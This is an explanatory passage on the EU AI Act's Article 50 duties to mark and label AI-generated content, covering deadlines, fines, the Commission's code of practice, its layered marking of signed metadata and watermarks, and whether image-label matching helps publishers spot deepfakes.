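The European Union puts the duty to identify generated content mainly on those who make or publish it. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers, who supply AI systems, must mark generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) summarises the legal definition of a deepfake as material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

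These duties began on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that this period has ended, so the marking rule now covers older systems too. According to COBALT (2026), another law firm, material already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, though the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

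The Act doesn't prescribe a particular technology. On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives the practical details. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling AI-Generated* (2026) lists four requirements for marks: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the code states that no single technique can currently meet all four for content that may spread online. Providers that sign the code must therefore use at least two layers for most content.

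IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, identifies the layers as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with optional fingerprinting or logging of outputs. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for the metadata, though the code doesn't name it. Providers must also give others a way to check whether a file came from their systems.

About 190 companies and organisations, including Google, had signed the code by the end of July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since recognised the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods meet the requirements. Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) points out that signing doesn't guarantee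 compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a company has met the requirements.

A text readout would not satisfy the marking duty, since it adds nothing to the file that another machine could detect. It could help a deployer somewhat, because whether a generated picture counts as a deepfake depends partly on what it shows. A publisher with thousands of generated pictures might use label matching to find those that seem to show real people or places and send them to an editor. The surveillance test of CLIP suggests that the editor would need to check them carefully. Any picture whose subject was missing from the candidate list might never reach the editor.
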